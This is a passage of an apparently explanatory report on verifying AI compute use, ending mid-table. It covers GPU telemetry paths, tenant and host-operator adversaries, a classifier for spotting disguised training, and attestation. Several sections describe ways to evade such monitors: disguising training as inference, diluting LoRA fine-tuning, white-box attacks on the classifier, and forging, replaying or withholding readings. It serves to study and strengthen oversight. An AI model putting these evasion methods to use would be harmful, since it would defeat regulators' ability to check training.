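# Tampering with evidence of AI compute use: the host operator and the tenant as adversaries

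## Compute evidence and the path it takes to a verifier

Compute evidence is any record that someone offers to show what an AI chip did over some period. It can be readings of the chip's power draw and temperature, signed reports from the chip itself, or measurements from an instrument outside it. Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Developers use them to train and run models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by passing large amounts of data through it. Inference runs a model without changing its weights, for example to answer a user's question.

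A GPU sits in a host, meaning a server with its operating system, firmware (the low-level software built into devices) and often a hypervisor. A hypervisor divides one server into several isolated virtual machines. The operator administers the host and usually has physical access to it. A tenant is a customer who runs an application on a host that someone else administers. The verifier judges the evidence. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a cloud provider is the verifier when it checks on its customers and the operator when a regulator checks on the provider.

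### Who wants the evidence

Regulators use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough proxy for its capability. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 floating-point operations to the federal government (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. At 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million GPU-hours, or a little under four months on 25,000 GPUs.

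Compute thresholds remain in law even though the order is no longer in force. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 and counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Determining whether a model falls under the law therefore requires evidence about this later work as well as the original training run. New York's RAISE Act applies the same threshold and counting method from 1 January 2027.

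Coverage under these state laws depends on a compute figure that the developer supplies. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to record their "computing assumptions" in a memorandum. Illinois will add independent audits in 2027, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes them as audits of safety compliance. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported compute and had no independent technical means of checking it.

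Export controls have begun to depend on how chips are used as well as where they go. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts selling their capacity to such a company. It relies on paperwork for evidence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers.

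Malaysia, which hosts many of the affected data centres, plans a law that would require them to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. An analyst in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) pointed out that asking data centres about their customers may not reveal who ultimately uses the chips, because colocation firms, which provide the building and power for other people's servers, may not know. In this report's terms, such a firm is often not the operator, because its customer administers the host.

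None of these rules requires readings from the GPUs themselves, but proposals go further. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe what the underlying log might contain. Each entry would give a workload's GPU-hours, user, GPU type and time window. Depending on the workload, it would also give the model and the data or code involved.

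Treaty proposals consider a stronger adversary. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that well-resourced states will try to subvert the agreed checks. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a US–China agreement under which neither side could start a training run above a set size without declaring it and accepting monitoring. Data centres might then have to hand over logs of their use. These logs would be only as reliable as the readings and records behind them, which come from the operator's machines.

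### From the sensor to the classifier

Suppose a GPU is drawing 640 watts. That number passes through seven places, which different people control, before it can influence a verifier's judgement.

1. A sensor on the GPU's circuit board measures the electrical current and voltage. The manufacturer decides how it works. After that, only someone with physical access to the board can interfere with it, which in practice means the operator. A tenant can change how much power the GPU really draws by changing its program, but the sensor still measures the true draw.

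2. The GPU's firmware turns the measurement into a figure in watts. NVIDIA writes this firmware and signs it, and its current data-centre GPUs check the signature before loading it. An honest figure at this step depends on NVIDIA and on that check holding. The operator can still choose between signed versions or switch the device off. Some researchers decline to assume even this much: Monfared and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for signals that remain useful when both the host and the GPU may be untrustworthy.

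3. The driver, the part of the operating system through which other software reaches the GPU, collects the figure from the firmware. Whoever administers the operating system installs the driver and can replace it. That is normally the operator. (When a cloud provider assigns a whole GPU to a customer's virtual machine, the customer runs the driver, and the provider needs another route to the readings.)

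4. A monitoring program asks for the figure through NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, which NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* describes as an interface for monitoring and managing its GPUs. The program adds a time from the host's clock and a label for the GPU. The operator can reconfigure or stop it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) calls this the main vulnerability of on-chip telemetry: software under the operator's control could report values that nobody measured, or repeat values from a permitted workload.

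5. The network carries the record to the verifier, usually starting with the operator's own switches. Encryption stops outsiders from changing the record on the way, but it gives no protection against the party that encrypts it. Anyone who runs a stretch of the network can also simply fail to deliver it.

6. The verifier's store keeps the record. If the verifier runs the store, its own staff and anyone who breaks in are the people to worry about. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, though, the company builds and keeps the database and the auditor examines it, so this step too would lie on the operator's side.

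7. A classifier, a program that assigns the readings to a category such as "training" or "not training", produces the judgement. The verifier controls it if it runs on the verifier's computers. If it runs on the operator's host, perhaps to avoid sending detailed readings off site, then the verifier also has to trust that the operator has not swapped it for a more permissive one.

A tenant confined to its application controls none of the seven. An operator controls the driver, the monitoring program and the start of the network route because it runs the machines. Rahman and Tajdari draw the same distinction between tenant and operator. Their results apply to an operator only if some hardware mechanism prevents the operator from switching off the readings, altering them, or feeding invented ones to the monitor.

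### What the readings contain

Rahman and Tajdari's study, from June 2026, used nine NVML counters and sampled each of them once a second.

| Counter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPU utilization (%) | Share of the sampling period in which the GPU was running any program |
| Memory utilization (%) | Share of the period in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory |
| Memory used (MB) | Memory in use on the GPU |
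| Power draw (W) | Electrical power |
| Temperature (°C) | Heat of the chip |
| SM clock (MHz) | Speed of the streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the calculating |
| Memory clock (MHz) | Speed of the GPU's memory |
| PCIe transmit (MB/s) | Data leaving the GPU over PCIe, its link to the rest of the server |
| PCIe receive (MB/s) | Data arriving over the same link |

Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and polling them does not measurably slow the workload. A profiler, a tool developers use to examine a program's behaviour in detail, can collect much more, but Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring scheme in which profiling added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

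A verifier who holds all nine numbers learns nothing directly about the model's weights, training data or code, which are the things a company would least like to hand over. The verifier therefore has to infer what the GPU was doing from the pattern of the numbers. A classifier can do this well when the numbers are genuine. In the same study, one distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

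None of the nine readings counts arithmetic operations, the unit used in the legal thresholds. A verifier with only these readings would have to estimate the total from GPU-hours and an assumed speed, much as in the calculation above. Chips that metered their own operations for a regulator would make this estimate unnecessary. The H100 already has internal performance counters that track operations, but Ansari notes that their designers meant them for debugging, not for resisting tampering. Ansari says governance-grade metering still needs research and development.

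### Attestation and nonces

An ordinary NVML reading carries no proof of where it came from. The usual remedy is attestation, in which a device reports its identity and the state of its software, and signs the report with a secret key held in its hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect a later change to the report. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe three roles in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), a general architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. With AI chips, the attester might be a GPU, the verifier a checking service, and the relying party a regulator deciding whether to accept a company's log. One body can be both verifier and relying party, as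 a treaty inspectorate probably would be. The chip's manufacturer normally vouches for the key.

The architecture allows evidence to include telemetry, but a signature covers only what reached the component that signs. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers, which depends on another component to supply its measurements. Anyone who relies on the chip's reports has to trust that component too. Similarly, if a power reading is signed after it passes through the driver, the signature would protect a false number just as well as a true one. This is why there is interest in a protected read path, a route from sensor to signature that the host's software cannot alter.

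A signature also doesn't show when a report was made, so a genuine report signed last month still has a valid signature today. To detect old reports, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, which the attester must include in the report before signing. If the signed report contains that nonce, the attester signed it after the verifier chose the number. The values in the report may still be older than the signature. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have generated them long before signing, for instance at start-up, and they leave it to the signer to make sure that the values are still fresh.

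### Four questions for any measurement

Birkholz and colleagues require a secure association between evidence and the thing it describes, because otherwise a verifier could accept a good report that belongs to another machine. In a data centre with thousands of identical GPUs, a genuine reading from the wrong one would be hard to notice.

A regulator who wants to add up GPU-hours needs to know when each reading began and ended, as well as when someone signed it. A trace (a sequence of readings over time) may be authentic in every entry and still describe an earlier period than the one the regulator is checking.

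A verifier can be misled about which workload produced a set of measurements even when every reading is accurate. A disguised workload is real computation reshaped so that accurate measurements of it look like something else, such as training that resembles inference. A substituted trace is a set of measurements that do not describe the GPU, interval or workload for which someone offers them. Better classifiers help against disguised workloads but not substituted traces, because a classifier that receives a genuine trace of inference will correctly label it inference, whatever the GPU in question was doing.

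Lifland divides an auditor's task into checking that the visible compute was used as claimed and checking that no other compute is hidden. Scher and Thiergart treat the second part as a budget, in which a data centre accounts for its chips' activity until too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The share that can go unverified depends on the size of the fleet. A company with a million H100s has 8.8 billion GPU-hours a year, and 1% of that is 88 million, more than the roughly 70 million that a 10^26-operation run would need. Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could hold the error in a compute disclosure to about 6%. That may well be accurate enough for a claim about what share of its compute a company spends on research, but at a company of this size it leaves room for several undeclared 10^26-operation runs.

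## A tenant who controls only its application

A tenant who wants to hide training from a cloud provider has far fewer ways to do it than an operator. Rahman and Tajdari define this adversary as one who controls user-space software (ordinary programs that run on an operating system) but not the host's operating system, hypervisor or hardware. The tenant does not control firmware either. It cannot alter power readings, replace them with readings from a different GPU, or stop the provider from collecting them. It can disguise its workload only by changing what the GPU computes.

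Whether a customer is a tenant in this sense depends on what it controls, whatever the rental contract calls it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes "bare metal" rentals, in which the customer is responsible for all the software on a server and the provider controls only the network. That customer could interfere with any reading that passes through the driver, and so has much of an operator's power without physical access. A tenant that broke out of its virtual machine through a security flaw would gain similar power. The provider's trust in its readings therefore depends on keeping customers' programs isolated from the host, whereas a regulator checking an operator would need protection built into the hardware.

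### The cloud provider as verifier

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. A provider would keep records of its largest customers' compute use, check what those customers report, and in some cases cut off their access. The provider already holds much of the necessary data because it bills for its hardware and monitors it for faults.

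A tenant can falsify some of this data more easily than the rest. It can give a false name and address, but it can do little to falsify the billing record, which shows what hardware it rented and for how long. Readings from the GPUs and the network are between these in difficulty, because the tenant can't change them directly but can change the workload that produces them, probably with some loss of performance. Providers do not normally inspect a customer's code or data.

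Heim and colleagues distinguish two judgements that a provider could make from these records. Compute accounting estimates how much computation a customer used, in its simplest form from GPU-hours and an assumed speed. This gives an upper limit even when the provider doesn't know what the customer was running. For example, 1,000 H100s can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in a month, so a customer who rented them for a month cannot have completed a 10^26-operation training run on them alone. Workload classification estimates what kind of work the customer was running. A provider needs it for its biggest customers, because a company that serves a popular model may rent as many GPUs as a company training one.

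The two methods would work alongside customers' declarations. A large customer would state what it planned to run, an automatic classifier would check the statement against the readings, and staff would follow up on uncertain results. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, because wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator could have serious consequences.

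### Splitting a run across providers

A tenant can also split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a bank's reporting threshold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) raised the possibility early and suggested that providers share information to identify buyers who spread their purchases. Under a law such as SB 53, the developer still has the same duties if it splits a run, since the threshold applies to the model's total compute, but a false total becomes harder for any one provider to notice.

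Heim and colleagues think that a well-placed threshold would discourage developers from splitting a training run across providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would have to find more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies can supply compute on that scale. The argument is weaker for a less ambitious developer, who could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations between only two providers and stay under a threshold of 10^26 at each.

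*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to catch such runs. It considers tenants who run the pieces one after another, run them in parallel while the pieces exchange updates, or disguise training as other work. Providers would verify their customers' identities and flag a job as possible training if it exceeded a limit on total operations, operations per second, or bandwidth between servers. They would share these records with each other or with a regulator. The scheme would then add up each customer's flagged jobs, including jobs that ran in parallel at different providers if they exchanged enough data.

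For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging single jobs from 10^24, which is roughly 1,000 H100s running for a month. A tenant would have to split a 10^26-operation run into more than 100 jobs to keep each below 10^24. To guard against a patient tenant, they would set the limit on speed so low that training a frontier model under it would take at least three or four years, by which time the rest of the field would have advanced.

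A tenant cannot evade these limits by masking, because it can add fake activity to a training run but cannot reduce the computation the run needs. However, a large inference service also exceeds the limits. Seferis and Fist accept the resulting false alarms because few customers operate at this scale and a regulator could inspect them individually.

They acknowledged that their scheme would fail if parallel pieces could train with almost no communication, but doubted that this would work at the frontier, since the decentralized methods they reviewed had trained models of at most a billion parameters. Start-ups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to Ansari. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which leaves much less traffic for providers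 to match up. These models are still far smaller than frontier ones.

Financial records could help where network records do not. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B under a proposed treaty's restrictions would cost about $441 million, and suggests that the governing body audit organizations suspected of undisclosed purchases. The estimate is for purchased hardware, but a tenant spending that much would also leave invoices.

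None of these checks can separate a large training run from a large inference service. Rahman and Tajdari make this point about structuring: nobody can add up the training correctly if tenants can pass it off as other work at each provider. Their experiment tests whether readings from individual GPUs can be used to distinguish training from inference.

### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. They trained a model in 867 of the runs and disguised the training in 421 of those. Another 352 runs were inference. In the remaining 185, the GPU was either idle or doing other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining or video rendering. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of five GPU-minutes each.

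For the main results, the researchers cut the telemetry into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each window, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. They gave these features to a random forest, a type of classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. The version they recommend for deployment first determines whether the workload is AI and, if so, then determines whether it is training or inference. The second stage uses patterns over time rather than the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, so a tenant gains nothing at that stage by holding its GPU at the power level typical of inference.

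Across the whole collection, the classifier labelled about 98.2% of windows correctly. This figure includes disguised training, but the classifier could have learned from other runs that used the same disguise. It recognized 98.9% of training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training. That false alarm rate would be a problem for a cloud provider, because a GPU that does nothing but inference fills 2,880 windows a day and would trigger about 88 false alarms on average. The classifier outputs a probability, so the provider could act only when the probability of training is higher, but it would then miss more training.

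The classifier was more than 99% accurate on ordinary workloads from a GPU model left out of its training data, and this held for all nine models. But a classifier trained on just one consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A provider would therefore need example data from a range of hardware, though not necessarily from every model it owns.

### Disguises that the classifier had not seen

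The researchers produced the disguised runs over five rounds. In each round, they designed new disguises against the current classifier, then retrained it on examples of them. They ended up with 20 families of evasion strategy. Some changed how heavily the program used the GPU, some reduced its memory use, and others imitated inference or non-AI work. Four families spread training over several GPUs. In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier's internal workings (white-box access).

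In every round, the retrained classifier detected 100% of the disguises it had already seen. A real tenant might invent a new one, so the researchers also used leave-one-strategy-out testing. They removed one family of disguises from the training data, trained the classifier on the rest, and measured how well it detected the missing family. They repeated this for each family.

| Round | Type of disguise | Detection before retraining | Detection after retraining without the tested family |
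|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed GPU utilization | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use, or imitation of other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training made to resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Training spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | White-box | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Rahman and Tajdari report a mean detection rate of 92.2% for unseen families, or 95.2% without the two white-box ones. These averages weight each family equally, but a tenant would look for the disguise most likely to work, and detection rates varied widely between families. The lowest rate without white-box access was 59.1%, for training that kept the GPU lightly used, and white-box access lowered the minimum to 42.6%, for a light form of fine-tuning mixed with inference.

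The left-hand detection column in the table shows how the classifier did when a new type of disguise first appeared. In round three it caught only about half. The right-hand column applies when the provider already has examples of related disguises from the same round. A provider that keeps up with published methods might be in that position against a tenant who copies them with small changes. The left-hand column is probably the better guide against a tenant who invents a new type of disguise.

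Detection was strongest for training spread over several GPUs, at 99.6% or higher for all four families even when the classifier had not seen the family under test. The GPUs have to exchange data as they train, which leaves patterns that are hard to disguise on every GPU at once. This is encouraging because large models need many GPUs. But the experiments used at most eight GPUs in a single server, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands connected by a different kind of network. The four families were also closely related, so the classifier had always learned from disguises similar to the one it was tested on.

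The attacks also did not use everything the threat model allows a tenant to do. Rahman and Tajdari built all their disguises with PyTorch, a widely used software framework for AI. A tenant controls its whole application, so it could write its own low-level GPU programs, which might give it finer control over the patterns in the telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari list this as untested. They also did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, a common use of rented GPUs, so the rate of false alarms in a working cloud is still unknown.

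### The physical-cost argument

Rahman and Tajdari argue that better disguises will run into a physical limit. Their argument has three premises.

1. The readings are honest. The tenant threat model assumes this, and the authors partly checked it by comparing the power reported by a desktop GPU with readings from a smart plug at the wall. In ordinary workloads, the two rose and fell almost watt for watt.

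2. Training costs more computation than inference. To run a model, a GPU performs a forward pass, which turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, and this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. A token (a word or part of a word) therefore costs about three times as much in training as in inference. Seferis and Fist use the standard estimate of six operations per weight for each training token, which comes to 420 billion operations for a model with 70 billion weights. Inference would need about 140 billion.

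3. The tenant cannot leave out the additional work. Without the backward pass it would have no updates to apply to the weights, and the program would no longer be training the model.

The paper concludes from this that a tenant can move its energy use around in time or do less training, but cannot make training use the same amount of energy as inference on the same number of tokens. The smart-plug test gave some support to the idea that disguising a workload itself uses extra power. Several disguises made the computer's main processor work hard, and the machine then drew 180–230 watts more than the GPU's telemetry showed, compared with 68–80 watts more in ordinary AI and scientific workloads.

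The conclusion is sound about how much compute training requires, and it supports compute accounting, because a tenant that has not rented enough GPU-hours cannot have done the training. It is much less useful for detecting training, because a provider can measure energy but usually does not know how many tokens a customer has processed. A GPU could draw 640 watts while training on some number of tokens or while running inference on about three times as many.

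The experiment gives reasons to doubt that the amount of work alone can identify training. The researchers ran 286 inference and other non-training configurations on one type of H100 and measured the ratio of calculation to memory traffic. In about 35% of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. The stage of their classifier that separates training from inference ignores absolute power levels, so its success comes mostly from the rhythm of the work. A tenant can change that rhythm without breaking any of the three premises.

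Light fine-tuning is the clearest example. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It still needs a backward pass, but it skips most of the calculation of changes to the frozen weights, so the usual factor of two overstates the computation involved. Its updates are also small and brief. When the researchers mixed LoRA with a lot of inference in the white-box round, the hardware still did all the physical work of the training, but the classifier missed it more than half the time. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* also found diluted LoRA the hardest case for a detector based on power-supply current.

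Watching for longer can also improve detection. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of a whole data centre whose operator was trying to hide training. The most effective disguise hid it in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day their method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. A cloud provider might similarly gain from watching a tenant for weeks, provided that the classifier's mistakes vary between windows rather than recurring for the same reason. Rahman and Tajdari's runs were too short to show whether they do.

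Cost may still deter a tenant whom the provider would not detect. Rahman and Tajdari consider diluting training with other work, or padding it with idle time, too expensive at frontier scale. If a tenant ran nine hours of inference as cover for every hour of training, a 10^26-operation run would take about 700 million H100-hours instead of 70 million, which hardly anyone could rent unnoticed. A fine-tuning job of 1,000 GPU-hours would take 10,000, which many companies could afford.

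The deterrent also depends on the inference being useless to the tenant. A company with millions of users has to run inference anyway, and could mix training into it at a much lower additional cost. Reinforcement learning further blurs the boundary between training and inference, because a model generates answers and then learns from their scores, so inference and weight updates alternate even when nobody is hiding anything. SB 53 counts this kind of training towards its threshold, but the study's categories of ordinary training do not include it. A group that wanted a model in order to cause serious harm might also not be deterred, because the group could be willing to wait longer and pay more than any business would.

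### If the tenant knows the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari call their white-box round a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer who infiltrates the regulator, steals the classifier and designs a workload around its exact weaknesses. The attacks in this round evaded the previous classifier up to 94% of the time. Retraining with examples of some white-box attacks raised detection of the others to between 43% and 87%. They think a verifier that keeps its classifier secret and up to date should rarely face conditions this bad.

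These conditions would probably be normal in an agreement between rival states. A state would be unlikely to let a foreign classifier be used to assess its data centres without first inspecting how it worked, to check that it was fair and did not leak secrets. Each side would then receive the details as part of the agreement and would not need to steal them. Theft between states is also a realistic possibility. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay about verification between rivals, assumes for its hardest case that both sides have the most advanced cyberattack capabilities in the world.

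A commercial cloud is closer to the situation Rahman and Tajdari have in mind. The provider need not show customers its classifier and can retrain it at any time, but the classifier may not stay secret. Rahman and Tajdari have released their own classifier and invited others to attack it, so a provider that used it unchanged would give every tenant white-box access. A provider could train a private version on its own data, but a tenant might build a close enough imitation from public examples to practise against. A tenant would also learn something from repeated attempts to evade the classifier if the provider questioned some of its jobs and not others.

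Even if the classifier is treated as public, other parts of a check can stay secret. Two states could agree on the method in advance and let the verifier choose, randomly and in secret, when to measure and which data to examine. This would make it harder for a tenant to disguise a workload only while it is being measured, but it would not help against a workload that always looked like inference.

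For a treaty, the 43–87% range is a better starting point than the 95.2% average, but it comes from a single white-box round with two families of attack. Rahman and Tajdari say more rounds are needed to find out whether resistance to such attacks keeps improving or whether an attacker who can see the classifier will always evade it, and how much performance the attacker would lose each time.

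## An operator who controls the host

An operator can change the readings without changing the computation, because the readings reach the verifier through software that the operator installed and can replace. A tenant can change the readings only by changing what its GPU computes. Rahman and Tajdari define the operator as an adversary who owns or runs the hardware, usually in a data centre, and wants to hide unauthorized training from an outside regulator. The operator controls all the software on the machines and decides which jobs run on them.

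Many real parties have more control than a tenant as defined here but less than a full operator. How each can tamper with the evidence depends on which parts of the server it controls.

### Levels of control

Each level below normally adds to the powers of the earlier ones.

1. A customer who controls only an application can change what the GPU computes. It can also falsify whatever the application itself records, such as a training log or the name of a job. It can't alter the provider's readings or stop the provider from taking them.

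2. A guest administrator controls the operating system inside a virtual machine. If the provider assigns a whole GPU to that machine, the guest also runs the driver, so it can alter or stop any NVML reading that the provider collects from inside the machine. This is the typical arrangement in NVIDIA's version of confidential computing, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*: the virtual machine receives a physical GPU and holds all the privileges needed to configure it. The provider still knows which GPU it assigned and for how long, and can still measure the network traffic.

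3. A bare-metal administrator controls all the ordinary software on a server, including the monitoring program and the clock that dates its readings. It can alter or stop everything that the server's operating system reports. The provider still has its network equipment, its power meters and perhaps the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server that lets administrators manage it from outside the operating system.

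4. A hypervisor administrator controls every virtual machine on the server. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a guide to AMD's confidential computing, list what this allows against an ordinary virtual machine. The administrator can read and change its memory, pause it, copy its state, move it elsewhere and control the devices attached to it. A monitoring program inside such a machine could receive false readings or lose hours of its record. A confidential VM, whose memory the hardware shields from the host's software, prevents most of this, but the administrator can still stop the machine.

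5. Whoever controls the firmware acts before any operating system starts. An operator can usually replace the server's own firmware, and Gu and colleagues assume that a hostile host may also update the GPU's. New GPU firmware would still need NVIDIA's signature. Someone who obtained the signing key, or found a flaw in the signature check, could make the GPU itself report false values. If the GPU then signed its reports, the signatures on those values would be genuine.

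6. Someone with physical access can unplug a GPU, move it, replace it or cut its power. With enough skill they can also attack the hardware that protects secret keys. Asad and colleagues cite several practical attacks that exploit access to a server's memory hardware, and hobbyists could mount one of them with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. An attacker who extracts an attestation key can produce reports that look genuine. Meters and probes outside the GPU are also within reach unless the verifier seals or watches them.

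Blocking evidence takes less control than forging it. If a GPU signed its own readings with a key the host could not reach, a bare-metal administrator could no longer forge them but could still shut down the program that forwards them. Confidential computing does not solve this. Gu et al. and Asad et al. both exclude availability from its guarantees, since whoever controls the power can always turn the machine off.

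Physical access is the hardest to guard against. Ansari argues that a treaty should require hardware that shows signs of tampering afterwards, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody could tamper with. Someone then has to look for those signs, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes random inspections of the chips.

The levels do not always come in this order. A colocation firm can cut the power to a customer's server or remove a GPU but has no account on the machine, while a bare-metal renter has an account but no physical access. A verifier may also trust the host and the GPU to different degrees. Monfared and colleagues consider four combinations, from an untrusted host with an untrusted GPU to a confidential-computing mode in which both take part. The four do not include a trustworthy GPU on an otherwise untrustworthy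 host, which is roughly what Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would need to work against an operator. Monfared and colleagues say that the H100 keeps no sealed log of its use, and that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters.

### Who counts as an operator

To work out which adversary it faces, a verifier has to look beyond the rental contract and ask whether the party that would gain from a false record, or its ally, controls any step between the sensor and the verifier.

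A lab that owns its data centre can tamper with the evidence at nearly every step, because it writes the application, administers the hosts and controls the building. No cloud provider can vouch for what it does, and Ansari points out that providers' billing and monitoring records do not cover on-premises compute. The distinction between tenant and operator still applies inside the company if a separate infrastructure team runs the research team's cluster. The company could then use telemetry to find a training project that its management had not approved. A regulator who received a report based on the same telemetry would have to consider that management might be behind the project.

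A tenant that colludes with its provider can gain an operator's powers without any new access to the machines. The provider can send the regulator altered readings, and the record may look just like that of an honest provider with an ordinary customer. Baker and colleagues suggest using a duty to report to work out who was responsible. A provider should notice a violation on its own machines before an international inspector does, so its failure to report one would be evidence against it. However, an honest provider would also fail to report a disguised violation that its classifier missed, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier missed the hardest disguise more than half the time. A provider may also have little reason to look closely, since reporting a large customer could mean losing that customer's business.

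A reseller is both a tenant and an operator. Suppose a company rents bare-metal servers from a large provider, divides them into virtual machines and rents those to its own customers. The company is the provider's customer, but it controls the operating system and acts as the host for its own customers. The provider's billing records list the reseller, not the people running the jobs, and the telemetry passes through software that the provider doesn't control. A regulator would need evidence from both companies and would have to consider whether the reseller had a reason to hide what its customers were doing.

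A bare-metal renter is easier to check than a lab that has the same control over software but also controls the building, because the renter's provider can meter the server's power. If the renter's telemetry showed an almost idle server while the meter showed it near full power, the provider would know something was wrong. Rahman and Tajdari's comparison of telemetry with smart-plug readings suggests that this method could catch large discrepancies, at least on a single desktop computer.

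A guest administrator with a whole GPU is the hardest case to fit into the definition of a tenant, because they control nothing on the host but run the driver that supplies the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to this case only if the provider collects its telemetry without going through the guest.

### Confidential computing protects a different party

Confidential computing assumes that the host is hostile, so it might seem to solve the operator problem. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how an untrustworthy provider could look at a customer's data, or pretend to run the customer's program while running a different one and returning false results. A protected environment in the processor or GPU makes both much harder. The provider would have to collude with the hardware's manufacturer to defeat it.

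Attestation works here because the customer wants the truth. The customer can ask for a report before it sends any data, and can use another provider if the report is missing or wrong. When an outside party verifies compute use, the customer may be the one training an undeclared model, and the host may be its accomplice or the same company. Both already know what the GPU is doing and may want to mislead the verifier. The verifier is the only party that doesn't know, and it has no data of its own to withhold.

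Several assumptions behind confidential computing fail when the tenant is the adversary. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's version protects the environment in which a program runs but trusts the program itself. Attestation identifies the software that the machine loaded but does not show whether that software does anything wrong, so a confidential virtual machine training a prohibited model could pass. An honest provider might even learn less about it than about an ordinary virtual machine, because the encryption shuts out honest and malicious hosts alike.

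The usual model also requires the customer to trust the cloud company not to physically attack the chips, even though the customer doesn't trust the hypervisor the company runs. A customer can probably accept this, since a provider caught attacking its customers' machines would lose their business. A verifier can't assume the same restraint from an operator it suspects of hiding a training run.

A verifier cannot always trust the manufacturer either. Baker and colleagues consider a coordinated government effort in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against the verifier. For example, if a Chinese inspectorate checked American data centres, it would rely on keys and firmware from NVIDIA, an American company.

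Baker and colleagues still see a use for these security features, but under different rules. A verifier would need permanent secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved system software. They count switching off an optional version as tampering. The chip would sign a certificate for each workload, and the operator must not be able to delete certificates or avoid creating them. They doubt that current chips' security features are strong enough for this.

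Confidential computing is easier to apply when the verifier takes part in the computation. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations. The evaluator wanted to keep its tests secret and the developer wanted to protect its model, so each had a reason to insist on a genuine attestation. When a regulator collects telemetry about somebody else's training run, the party running it has no such reason.

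### What an operator can do to the evidence

Rahman and Tajdari warn of forged readings, readings substituted from permitted work, replays of old readings and a classifier replaced with a more permissive one. Baker and colleagues worry about another threat, withheld records. The table groups these threats by the property the verifier was relying on.

| Kind of tampering | What the verifier receives | Property that fails | How a disguised workload differs |
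|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Readings that no sensor took | Origin: a sensor measured these values | A sensor really measured its readings |
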